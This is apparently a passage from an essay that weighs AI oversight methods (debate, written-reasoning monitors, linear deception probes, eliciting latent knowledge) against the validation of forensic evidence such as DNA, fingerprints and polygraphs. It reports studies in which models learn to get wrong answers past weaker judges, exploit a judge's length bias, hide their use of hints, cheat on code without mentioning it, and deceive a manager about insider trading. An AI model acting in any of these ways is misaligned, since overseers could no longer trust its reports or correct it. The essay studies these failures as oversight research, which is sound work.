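
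Most early debate experiments hid a long text from the judge and let the debaters read it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be right or wrong. Debate helped their judges when the debaters were human, but not when the debaters were GPT-4.

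Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, who became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and images, including tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting a text that the judge could not read.

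More recent studies have tested debate without hiding a text from the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro and colleagues asked human judges about scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question in three short turns. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

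The debate result is less impressive than the 16-point rise suggests. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people, so its true final accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. Chance could also explain the difference between the debate group's final score and the consultancy group's 48.8%.

Judges' confidence was a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. Across the conditions that Carro and colleagues pooled, 61.3% of verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 75% when judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer could treat all the less confident verdicts as inconclusive, but that would leave only 27.6% of all verdicts to use.

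AI judges had mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. All three small open models did worse after the debates. The largest drop was from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about as accurate as guessing.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model criticised the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with a version in which the first model argued for its solution without a critic. They scored the judge by averaging its accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones.

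| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solved alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

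Debate could help even when the judge was much less able than the critic. Gemini 3 Flash, as the judge, could solve only an eighth of the puzzles, but it could check a critic's claim that a solution did not fit one of the examples. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the judge did much less of its own checking when there was a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were testimony. The explanation remains a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

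The judges did equally well when the researchers removed the rebuttals, so a single independent criticism provided most of the benefit. Wider gaps in ability may still make oversight less reliable. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success became less likely in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

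### Training models to debate

Supporters mainly want to use debate in training, where a model has many chances to learn what a judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in this training.

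Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions, but the share of correct solutions eventually fell because the model was learning to get wrong ones past the judge. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for matching the correct answers.

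After peaking, accuracy stayed close to its highest level with a critic but declined without one. This difference matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer who did not have the answers would not have known when to stop training.

Debate alone was not enough, however. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated flaws. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

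People have comparable weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative rhetoric shifted human judges about nine percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

### Forensic experts before a jury

An American criminal trial is a much older form of debate judged by non-experts. The prosecution presents a forensic expert, the defence can challenge the expert's testimony, and the jury decides whom to believe. For *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (2009), Garrett and Neufeld read the transcripts of 137 trials in which the prosecution called a forensic analyst and the jury convicted someone whom DNA later cleared.

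In 82 of the trials (60%), prosecution analysts gave invalid testimony, meaning that their conclusions misstated the data or had no data to support them. The 72 analysts came from 52 laboratories, medical practices and hospitals in 25 states, so a few rogue experts cannot explain the result. Analysts gave invalid testimony about blood typing in 57 of 100 trials, hair in 25 of 65, and fingerprints in 1 of 13.

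Some of the flaws were simple enough for a juror to understand. In 1979 a jury in Illinois convicted Gary Dotson of rape. The analyst testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which only 11% of white people have. But the victim also had type B blood, and the sample contained her fluids, which alone could have produced the result, so any man could have left the semen. A defence lawyer who knew the science could have exposed the flaw by asking about the victim's blood type.

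Defence lawyers rarely questioned analysts about invalid claims, and defence experts testified in only 19 of the 137 trials. Courts often refused to pay for an expert when the defendant could not afford one. Even a correct expert could fail to persuade the jury. Gerald Davis's expert, who was paid $100, testified that it was "an absolute medical certainty" that the semen was not Davis's. The jury convicted Davis anyway, and West Virginia's highest court upheld the verdict.

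These trials cannot show how often a challenge fails, because they all ended in the conviction of an innocent person. If a defence expert had exposed a false claim and the jury had acquitted, the trial would not have been in the sample. Garrett and Neufeld, who had each represented some of the exonerated defendants, also caution that the sample cannot show how common invalid testimony is in other trials. They do not claim that the invalid testimony caused the convictions, since prosecutors almost always had other evidence.

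### Giving the defence an expert

A supporter of AI debate could reply that most of these trials were not fair debates, because the prosecution had a laboratory and the defence lawyer often had no scientific help. In an AI debate, both sides can be copies of the same model with the same information.

CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025) describes an experiment by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett that shows how much an opposing expert can matter. They assigned 1,716 mock jurors to different versions of a robbery trial. Without fingerprint evidence, 24% voted to convict. When a prosecution expert testified that the defendant's fingerprints matched and nobody replied, 76% did.

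The effect of a defence expert depended on what the expert said. When the expert explained in general terms that fingerprint comparison is subjective, 58% of jurors still voted to convict. That fell to 38% when the expert had examined the prints and found them inconclusive, and to 32% when the expert said they could not be the defendant's. Directly contradicting the prosecution expert removed about 85% of that expert's effect.

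But the imaginary case had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the jurors became more accurate. A defence expert who was wrong might have persuaded just as many of them. Two evenly matched experts can lead a jury to ignore good evidence as well as bad.

Cross-examination without an opposing expert seems to be less dependable. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, found in an experiment that it did not affect verdicts. Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper (2025), in *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence*, found that it made 114 participants less certain about an expert's statements, and that further questioning by the expert's own side did not restore their certainty. These findings are compatible, because a juror can become less certain and still vote to convict.

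*Up to the Courts* (Skene, 2018) explains that cross-examination is especially weak against a judgement that depends on trained perception. A lawyer can ask why two marks match, but the examiner can answer that they look the same to someone with enough experience. Skene therefore thinks jurors need measured error rates, but examiners may not have any. In 2008 Judge Jed Rakoff asked a firearms examiner for his error rate. The examiner said it was zero and, when asked how that was possible, explained that "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted."

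An objection is also uninformative if the opponent would have made it whether or not the claim was sound. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes a study in which 95% of lawyers said they would try to exclude the other side's expert, and the validity of the expert's research did not affect their decision. Objections from an AI critic told to attack every answer are uninformative for the same reason. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could agree with the solution, so its disagreement was more informative.

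### Debate by the forensic standard

As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented production use of these methods at leading AI companies. The evidence for the methods therefore comes from experiments, and there is no public record of everyday use to audit.

Many of the experiments report average accuracy, which can be misleading. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 reports, of which 950 are right. A judge who accepts 90% of the right reports and 30% of the wrong ones makes the correct decision 89% of the time. A judge who accepts every report without reading it is correct 95% of the time, but accepts all 50 wrong reports, while the first judge accepts only 15. An overseer worried about wrong reports should look at the false positive rate, which is 30% for the first judge and 100% for the second.

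Elasky and colleagues found that, in the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and had little effect on how often the judge rejected correct solutions. By PCAST's standard, the next steps would be to calculate an upper bound on the remaining false positive rate for the intended use and to have another group reproduce the result.

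Training can also make a measured rate out of date, because the model may learn which errors its judge misses. Researchers would then have to test the judge on the kinds of wrong answers the trained model produces.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a system that keeps an AI agent's long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. The system makes the agent more cautious after each harmful action and less cautious after each safe one. This requires someone to find out after each action whether it caused harm, but an overseer never gets that feedback on a report that nobody can check.

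Debate may also fail to reduce a question to something that the judge can check. Suppose the FBI and the Spanish police had debated the Madrid fingerprint before a jury. They could have narrowed their dispute to whether the upper left part of the print came from a separate touch. The jurors would not have known how to read that smudge, whereas the hospital's judge could read the last file. Debates between AI systems that interpret X-rays or another model's activations could have the same problem.

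Other questions can be split into parts, but the answers to those parts are hard to combine. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that a model is safe. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, a judge could assess every paper correctly and still be far too confident that the model is safe. They argue that existing methods, including debate, do not handle this problem well enough.

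Defenders of debate can reply that it can be useful without settling every question. A judge who is right more often provides a better training signal, and Kenton and colleagues showed that a better signal can keep a model from getting worse. This is a good reason to use debate in training, but the overseer still needs separate evidence before relying on the trained model's reports.

Defenders can also point out that PCAST accepts subjective methods if researchers test them as a whole. Researchers could treat the debaters and the judge as a single examiner and count its wrong verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing with tasks that experts can mark but non-experts cannot, and with research problems that scientists solved after the model's training cutoff. Such tests could establish an error rate for those questions, but that rate might not carry over to questions that nobody can answer.

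The same approach could test whether debate helps with trained perception. Researchers could have two AI systems argue over fingerprint pairs from the FBI's studies in front of untrained judges, and count how often the judges accepted a false match. If the debaters could not put the relevant differences into words, the judges would do no better than untrained people who looked at the prints without hearing a debate.

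## Evidence from how a method works inside

A known-answer test counts right and wrong answers without showing how a method produced them. PCAST saw no alternative to such tests for fingerprint comparison, because nobody has specified the steps an examiner takes. The steps for analyzing DNA from a single person are specified, and scientists have measured how reliable each one is, so PCAST accepted the method without a black-box study. AI researchers hope to get similar evidence from a model's written reasoning or internal activity, which might show whether a report is honest even when nobody can check it.

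### DNA from one person

A DNA profile lists the lengths of repetitive stretches of DNA at certain places on the chromosomes, called loci. In each stretch a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone inherits one copy of each locus from each parent, so a profile has one or two lengths at each locus. American laboratories used 13 loci when PCAST wrote its report.

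The analyst extracts the DNA, makes millions of copies of these segments, and measures their lengths. Tens of thousands of biology laboratories already used the copying technique, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). The measurements have a standard deviation of about 0.05 DNA letters. Two variants differ by at least one letter, so a measurement would have to be off by half a letter, or ten standard deviations, for the analyst to confuse them. Two full profiles match if they have the same lengths at every locus, so the analyst has very little to judge.

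Two people can still share a profile by chance. To estimate how often, the FBI measured how common each variant was among about 200 unrelated people from each of six population groups. If two variants at a locus have frequencies p and q, the share of people with both is 2pq, because either variant could have come from either parent. With frequencies of 20% and 25%, that is 10%. If the pair at each of the 13 loci were this common, the probability that a random person had the same profile would be 0.1^13, or 1 in 10 trillion.

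This multiplication assumes that the variants are independent, which is not quite true, because people tend to have children within their own population group. In 1996 the National Research Council thought this would change the result by no more than a factor of 10, but later work at NIST suggested that the error could be substantially larger. In the example, even a thousandfold error would leave a probability of 1 in 10 billion. Relatives are a more important exception, because the probability can be around 1 in 100,000 for a parent, child or sibling, and identical twins should match at every locus.

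Researchers could hardly have established such figures with a known-answer test. By the rule for error-free trials, they would need about 30 billion independent comparisons to show that false matches are rarer than 1 in 10 billion. The calculation instead combines frequencies that researchers can measure in a few hundred people, using rules from genetics that scientists have tested separately.

The calculation covers only coincidental matches, but laboratories also make mistakes. German police spent years looking for a woman whose DNA had turned up at more than 40 crime scenes, including six murders. She worked at the factory that made the swabs for collecting DNA, and had contaminated them. If mistakes like this caused a false match in one case in 1,000 (an invented figure), it would hardly matter whether the probability of a coincidence was 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10 trillion. PCAST therefore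 still wants analysts to take known-answer tests. It also criticises American laboratories for not routinely publishing their errors. The Netherlands Forensic Institute published its own in 2014.

### The Castro case

Early DNA testing was much less reliable, although people called it infallible when it reached the courts in the late 1980s. In *People v. Castro* (1989), New York prosecutors wanted to use DNA evidence against a janitor accused of murdering a woman in the Bronx. After a 15-week pretrial hearing, the independent experts for both sides agreed that the evidence was not scientifically reliable, and the judge excluded it.

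The biology behind DNA analysis was sound, but the testing laboratories had no validated, consistent procedures for defining a DNA pattern, deciding whether two patterns were close enough to match, or calculating the probability of a chance match. Scientists from the FBI, the National Academy of Sciences, and elsewhere then helped develop reliable procedures. PCAST partly credits judges who insisted on proof and the many molecular biologists who used DNA analysis in medicine and agriculture. These biologists understood the technique and did not depend on police work for their living, and bite-mark comparison had no similar group of outside experts.

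### DNA mixtures

When several people have touched a door handle, a swab may pick up DNA from all of them. The laboratory work is the same as for one person, but the result shows everyone's variants together, and the analyst has to work out which belong to whom. If there is little DNA, some variants may not appear at all. PCR also produces small false signals next to the real ones, and these can look like DNA from a minor contributor.

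Analysts used to resolve these problems largely by judgement, with poor results. PCAST describes an experiment in which Dror and Hampikian gave 17 analysts a mixture from a real rape case, without the background information the original experts had. The original experts had concluded that a suspect could have contributed to the mixture. Only one of the 17 agreed, and 12 excluded him. When laboratories in Texas changed how they handled missing variants, the stated probability of a chance match in one case went from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36.

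Many laboratories now use probabilistic genotyping software, such as STRmix and TrueAllele. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed DNA is if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did instead:

LR = Σ w(g) × P(g | suspect contributed) ÷ Σ w(g) × P(g | suspect did not contribute)

Here g is one way of dividing the variants among the contributors, and w(g) measures how well that division explains the strength of the signals. The software sums over all the divisions it allows.

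Suppose a mixture from two people shows four variants at one locus, A, B, C and D, each with a frequency of 10%, and the suspect has A and B. If the suspect contributed, the other person must have C and D, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the suspect did not contribute, two unknown people could have supplied the four variants in six ways, each with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, which totals 0.0024. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.0024, or about 8. In a sample from one person, the same two variants would give a ratio of 50.

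If the signals for A and B are much stronger than those for C and D, one person probably left most of the DNA and has both A and B. If the software treats this as certain, only one of the six divisions remains and the ratio rises to 50. This assumption changes the result by a factor of six at one locus, and would change it by 6^13, or about 13 billion, over 13 such loci. The mathematics is correct either way, so somebody has to test whether the software's assumptions about the signals are right.

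In 2016, PCAST accepted the software only for the kinds of DNA mixture where published tests supported it. For the two leading programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, these were mixtures of up to three people with enough DNA overall. In three-person mixtures, the person who contributed least had to account for at least 20% of the DNA. There was little evidence beyond this range. Studies of four-person mixtures had tested TrueAllele on 7 and 17 different mixtures, and STRmix on 2 and 3. PCAST noted that researchers in human genetics would typically use hundreds of samples to validate an important diagnostic method.

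### Validation by the software's makers

In a murder case in upstate New York, STRmix and TrueAllele were used on a sample outside the tested range and gave different results on whether about 1% of the DNA came from the defendant. The judge excluded the software evidence in August 2016, and the defendant was later acquitted.

In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) describes a meeting with the developers of both programs. John Buckleton, of STRmix, agreed that the software needed testing on different kinds of mixtures. Mark Perlin, of TrueAllele, argued that testing was unnecessary because it was mathematically impossible for his software's likelihood-ratio approach to incorrectly implicate anyone. PCAST rejected this argument because the ratio depends on assumptions about DNA profiles, and those assumptions could be wrong.

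TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, had published tests, but critics object to who ran them. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, point out that Perlin, the company's chief executive, co-authored seven of the eight TrueAllele validation studies that NIST had listed. In the eighth, he and two of his employees were thanked for their guidance.

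In its reply to PCAST, Cybergenetics said that seven of its studies had passed peer review, that courts had upheld the software after ten challenges, and that defence lawyers could test it for free. The company also called PCAST's limits arbitrary, including the one on the number of contributors. By June 2026 it was advertising a larger number of favourable rulings in *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* (2026).

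The offer of free testing is the company's best argument, since it lets opponents look for mistakes on samples they choose. The rulings are much weaker evidence, since courts also admitted bite-mark comparisons for decades. The limits mark where the published evidence ended. They are arbitrary in that software does not suddenly fail when a contributor's share falls from 20% to 19%. The company could extend them by publishing more tests, preferably run by people with no stake in the result.

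Some critics want defence lawyers to have the software's source code. Abebe and colleagues reply that reading the code can reveal programming mistakes but not how often the software gives a wrong answer, so the defence also needs to run the software on samples like the one in the case.

*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), NIST's review of the whole field, calls probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for deciding whose DNA is in a mixture. But the reviewers found that the public validation data lacked the detail an outsider would need to judge how reliable the method is. Several laboratories offered to let the reviewers inspect their data privately. The reviewers declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

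Butler and colleagues also stress that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. In one study they describe, researchers ran STRmix and TrueAllele on 48 known mixtures and made 152 comparisons. In 52% of them the two programs' ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other, but in 26% they differed by a factor of at least 10,000. Most of these differences would not have affected the conclusion. In one case, however, the STRmix ratio supported including a person by a factor of more than a million, while the TrueAllele ratio supported excluding the same person by a factor of more than ten million.

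Researchers can still test whether the ratios are too high overall. If the software's probabilities are right, people who did not contribute to the sample will have an average ratio of 1, so no more than one in 1,000 of them should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. One study that Butler and colleagues cite published 56,857 ratios for known non-contributors, which is enough to check ratios of about 1,000. Directly checking ratios around a billion would take more than a billion comparisons. For ratios that high, a court relies mostly on the software's model of how DNA behaves, and it has the most reason to trust that model when the sample resembles those in the tests.

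### The polygraph

Polygraph examiners also measure real bodily reactions. The machine records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, and the examiner compares the reactions to different questions. Lying can make people anxious, and anxiety affects all three measurements. But the fear of being disbelieved can affect them too, and scientists know of no bodily reaction that occurs only when someone lies.

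In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council reviewed 57 selected studies, most of them laboratory experiments in which the researchers knew who was lying. Examiners told liars from truth-tellers much better than chance, but far from perfectly, when they asked about a specific incident and the subjects had not learned how to beat the test. In a typical laboratory experiment, a randomly chosen liar would score as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 86% of the time.

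The American government also used the polygraph to screen employees who were not suspected of anything in particular. The council expected it to be less accurate for this purpose, because the questions are vaguer and examiners know less about what they are looking for. It illustrated the problem with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, including ten spies, and generously assumed that the 86% figure was 90%:

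| Threshold for failing the test | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the stricter setting, only one in 200 people who fail is a spy. Spies are so rare that most tests would perform poorly here, but the polygraph's uncertain mechanism adds to the problem. An error rate measured on students lying about a mock theft may not apply to frightened employees or trained spies, and no theory of the signal is precise enough to predict how much the rate would change. A spy may also learn to produce the reactions of an honest person. The council concluded that the test was not accurate enough to justify relying on it for security screening.

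### Written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. An overseer who could trust this text would know how the model reached its answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it describes the steps that produced the answer. But a model can write a plausible argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and the model's reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers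 also trained models in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. It compared a model's answers to pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that consistently answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, is probably not basing its answers on the arguments. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model looks very unreliable in the test with planted hints. The paired questions can expose only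 reasoning that leads to a contradiction, and a model can hide its use of a hint without contradicting itself.

*Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of reasoning models, reviews several other methods, including cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it or paraphrasing it to see whether the answer changes. It cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. A developer therefore cannot measure a model's faithfulness once and apply the figure in every setting.

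Chen and colleagues' test may understate how much written reasoning reveals, because a model can copy a suggested answer without reasoning about it. METR repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, and the models almost always revealed that they were using the hints. The same year, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that an AI monitor caught 95% of a model's attempts to cheat on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the model's actions.

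Reasoning is therefore most informative when the model needs it to do the task. Training can make it less informative. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

### Detectors that read internal activity

Some researchers try to detect deception from a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text, so that they need not rely on what it writes. The simplest detector is a linear probe. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

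score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The h values are the activations and the w values are the weights. Researchers fit the weights to examples labelled honest or deceptive, and the probe then flags any new answer whose score is above a threshold.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research tested such probes on Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained one probe on simple facts, instructing the model to be honest in some cases and dishonest in others. They then tried the probes in more realistic settings, such as one where the model trades shares on inside information and hides this from its manager. The probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers. The researchers still considered them too unreliable to be a robust defence.

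These figures are much better than the polygraph's, but they leave the same question about what the signal means. A probe trained on a model told to lie might respond to the instruction, to role-play, or to the topic of deception, as well as to deception itself. Ordinary chats contain little of any of these, so the 1% figure gives little idea of how often the probe would flag an honest model discussing fraud.

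### The missing labels

Chughtai later co-wrote a critique of the whole field, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). It argues that researchers cannot yet measure how well any deception detector works, because they lack examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. It focuses on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. To label an example, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

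Some apparent deception may be only a habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner will believe. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically. It may have been hiding its bias from the monitor, or may just have learned a way of writing.

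A model that says something false may also be playing a part, as an actor does, rather than trying to deceive. MASK, a widely used honesty test, includes a scenario in which the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering eyes, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, its answer was very often an AI researcher.

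In other cases the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. The effect was much weaker when they told Gemini to pretend to be Qwen. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, Gemini was answering honestly when it falsely said it was Qwen.

Wrong labels can make a poor detector look good. Suppose 90 of 100 examples labelled deceptive are really role-play. A detector that recognises role-play and misses all ten genuine deceptions will score 90%, while one that finds only the genuine deceptions will score 10%. Collecting more examples of the same kind would make these scores more precise, but they would still be just as misleading.

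One possible reply is to study lies instead of deception, as Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) do. They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. Researchers then don't need to know the model's purpose, and lies are easier to produce in large numbers. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether a character's false statement counts as a lie.

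Another reply is to take the labels from written reasoning, since a model that writes "I will mislead the user" leaves little doubt about its intent. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models, which struggle with complicated schemes unless they can write their thoughts down. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest. A detector could then score well by recognising written plans to deceive, and would fail on models that deceive without writing their plans down, which are the models overseers most need it for.

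Developers could also train a model to deceive, or collect cases from real use, but they would still have to interpret the model's motives. A detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, since machine learning systems often handle harder cases than those they were trained on. Smith and colleagues agree that this is possible, but confirming it would require trustworthy examples of strategic deception.

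They suggest getting better labels by varying the situation and checking whether the behaviour follows the supposed motive. If a model gives a false answer when the listener is likely to believe it, but not when the listener already knows the truth, habit is a less likely explanation. This takes many experiments for each example, but even a few dozen well-established cases could be more useful than thousands of doubtful ones.

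The objection is strongest against claims about intent. If an overseer only needs to know whether a model is withholding a password that researchers gave it, the label is reliable and a known-answer test can produce a meaningful error rate. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector with any real signal could be useful, such as for choosing which transcripts people should read. Police can similarly use a polygraph to decide whom to investigate further, without treating the result as proof.

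### When a mechanism could replace a test

Single-source DNA analysis needed no black-box study because scientists had measured every step and knew how to combine the results. The developers of a language model can repeat its every calculation exactly, but they lack a tested rule for inferring from those calculations that, for example, an answer is honest. Until they have one, probes and the model's written reasoning each need their own test on cases with known answers.

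The DNA approach already works for parts of some AI reports. If a model writes a program to calculate an average from a hospital's records, a programmer can check the program and run it again without needing to know how often the model gets averages right. But validating the model's explanation of why the average rose still requires testing its judgement.

Even partial knowledge of a mechanism can improve known-answer tests. Geneticists know that DNA mixtures are harder to interpret when they have more contributors, less DNA or more shared variants, so they know which samples to include in a test and when a case falls outside the tested range. AI developers rarely know the comparable factors for their methods. The work on written reasoning suggests that one is whether the model could have done the task without writing its reasoning down. A developer could measure this for each task and report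 a monitor's error rate separately for the two groups of tasks.

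## From questions that can be checked to questions that cannot

To test whether its examiners can link a bullet to a gun, a firearms laboratory can fire the gun and give them the bullet. The examiners then answer the same question they answer in court, and the laboratory knows the answer. For some AI reports, nobody can create such a case. Suppose a model more capable than any person reports that its successor would never deceive the people relying on it, even if put in charge of a country's power grid. Developers can test weaker models, simulated power grids and goals they planted themselves, but they have no case of the same kind with a known answer, so they have to test the model's reports on questions they can check and assume that the results carry over.

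Courts make a similar assumption when they accept DNA software outside its tested range, but in that case a laboratory can extend the range by mixing more samples and testing the software on them.

### Two reporters with identical scores

Let C be the set of questions whose answers somebody can check, and U the set whose answers nobody can. Reporter T always gives the true answer. Reporter S agrees with T on every question in C but gives false answers to some questions in U:

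T(x) = S(x) for every x in C

T(x) ≠ S(x) for some x in U

Any test that scores only answers to questions in C gives T and S the same result, and a longer test does not help. By Bayes' rule,

odds of T against S after the test = odds before × P(answers | T) ÷ P(answers | S)

Both reporters give the same answers, so the last fraction is 1. An overseer who considered T and S equally likely before asking 10,000 questions should still do so afterwards. The test can rule out only reporters that make mistakes on C.

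A sceptic could reply that every test has this weakness. A fingerprint examiner who has been right about every print so far could be wrong about every print from tomorrow on, and no past test could exclude that. Nobody worries about this because nothing would cause such a change. The argument about T and S therefore matters only if a reporter like S could plausibly arise.

### The diamond in the vault

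In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe how ordinary training might produce one. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond by operating complicated machinery in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best to them.

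Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might end with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video would look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the system must have worked out that the camera would no longer show the room. The problem is how to get that information out of its calculations.

The developers could train an extra component, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from those calculations, using simple cases that people can label with confidence. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on these cases: a direct translator, which reports what the system has worked out about the room, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video.

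| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | Diamond | Stolen | Safe |

The two reporters give different answers only in the bottom row's case, and people would label that case wrongly, so including it in the training data would favour the human simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and get 100 wrong, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 9,900.

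Christiano and colleagues considered favouring whichever reporter was simpler or needed less computation, since a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But translation could be more complicated than simulating a human if the system represented the world in an unfamiliar way, for example as the positions of atoms instead of as objects and people.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects any training method with an imaginable case of failure. Its counterexamples therefore show that a human simulator, a reporter that gives the answers a human would give instead of reporting what the AI knows, could arise, not that one probably would. The paper considers it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, and Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

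### Models that follow the grader

Experiments on reinforcement learning provide some evidence about what training favours. In this kind of training, a grader, often an automated program, scores a model's outputs, and the model learns to score highly. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does whatever the grader rewards behaves like one that does what the developers want.

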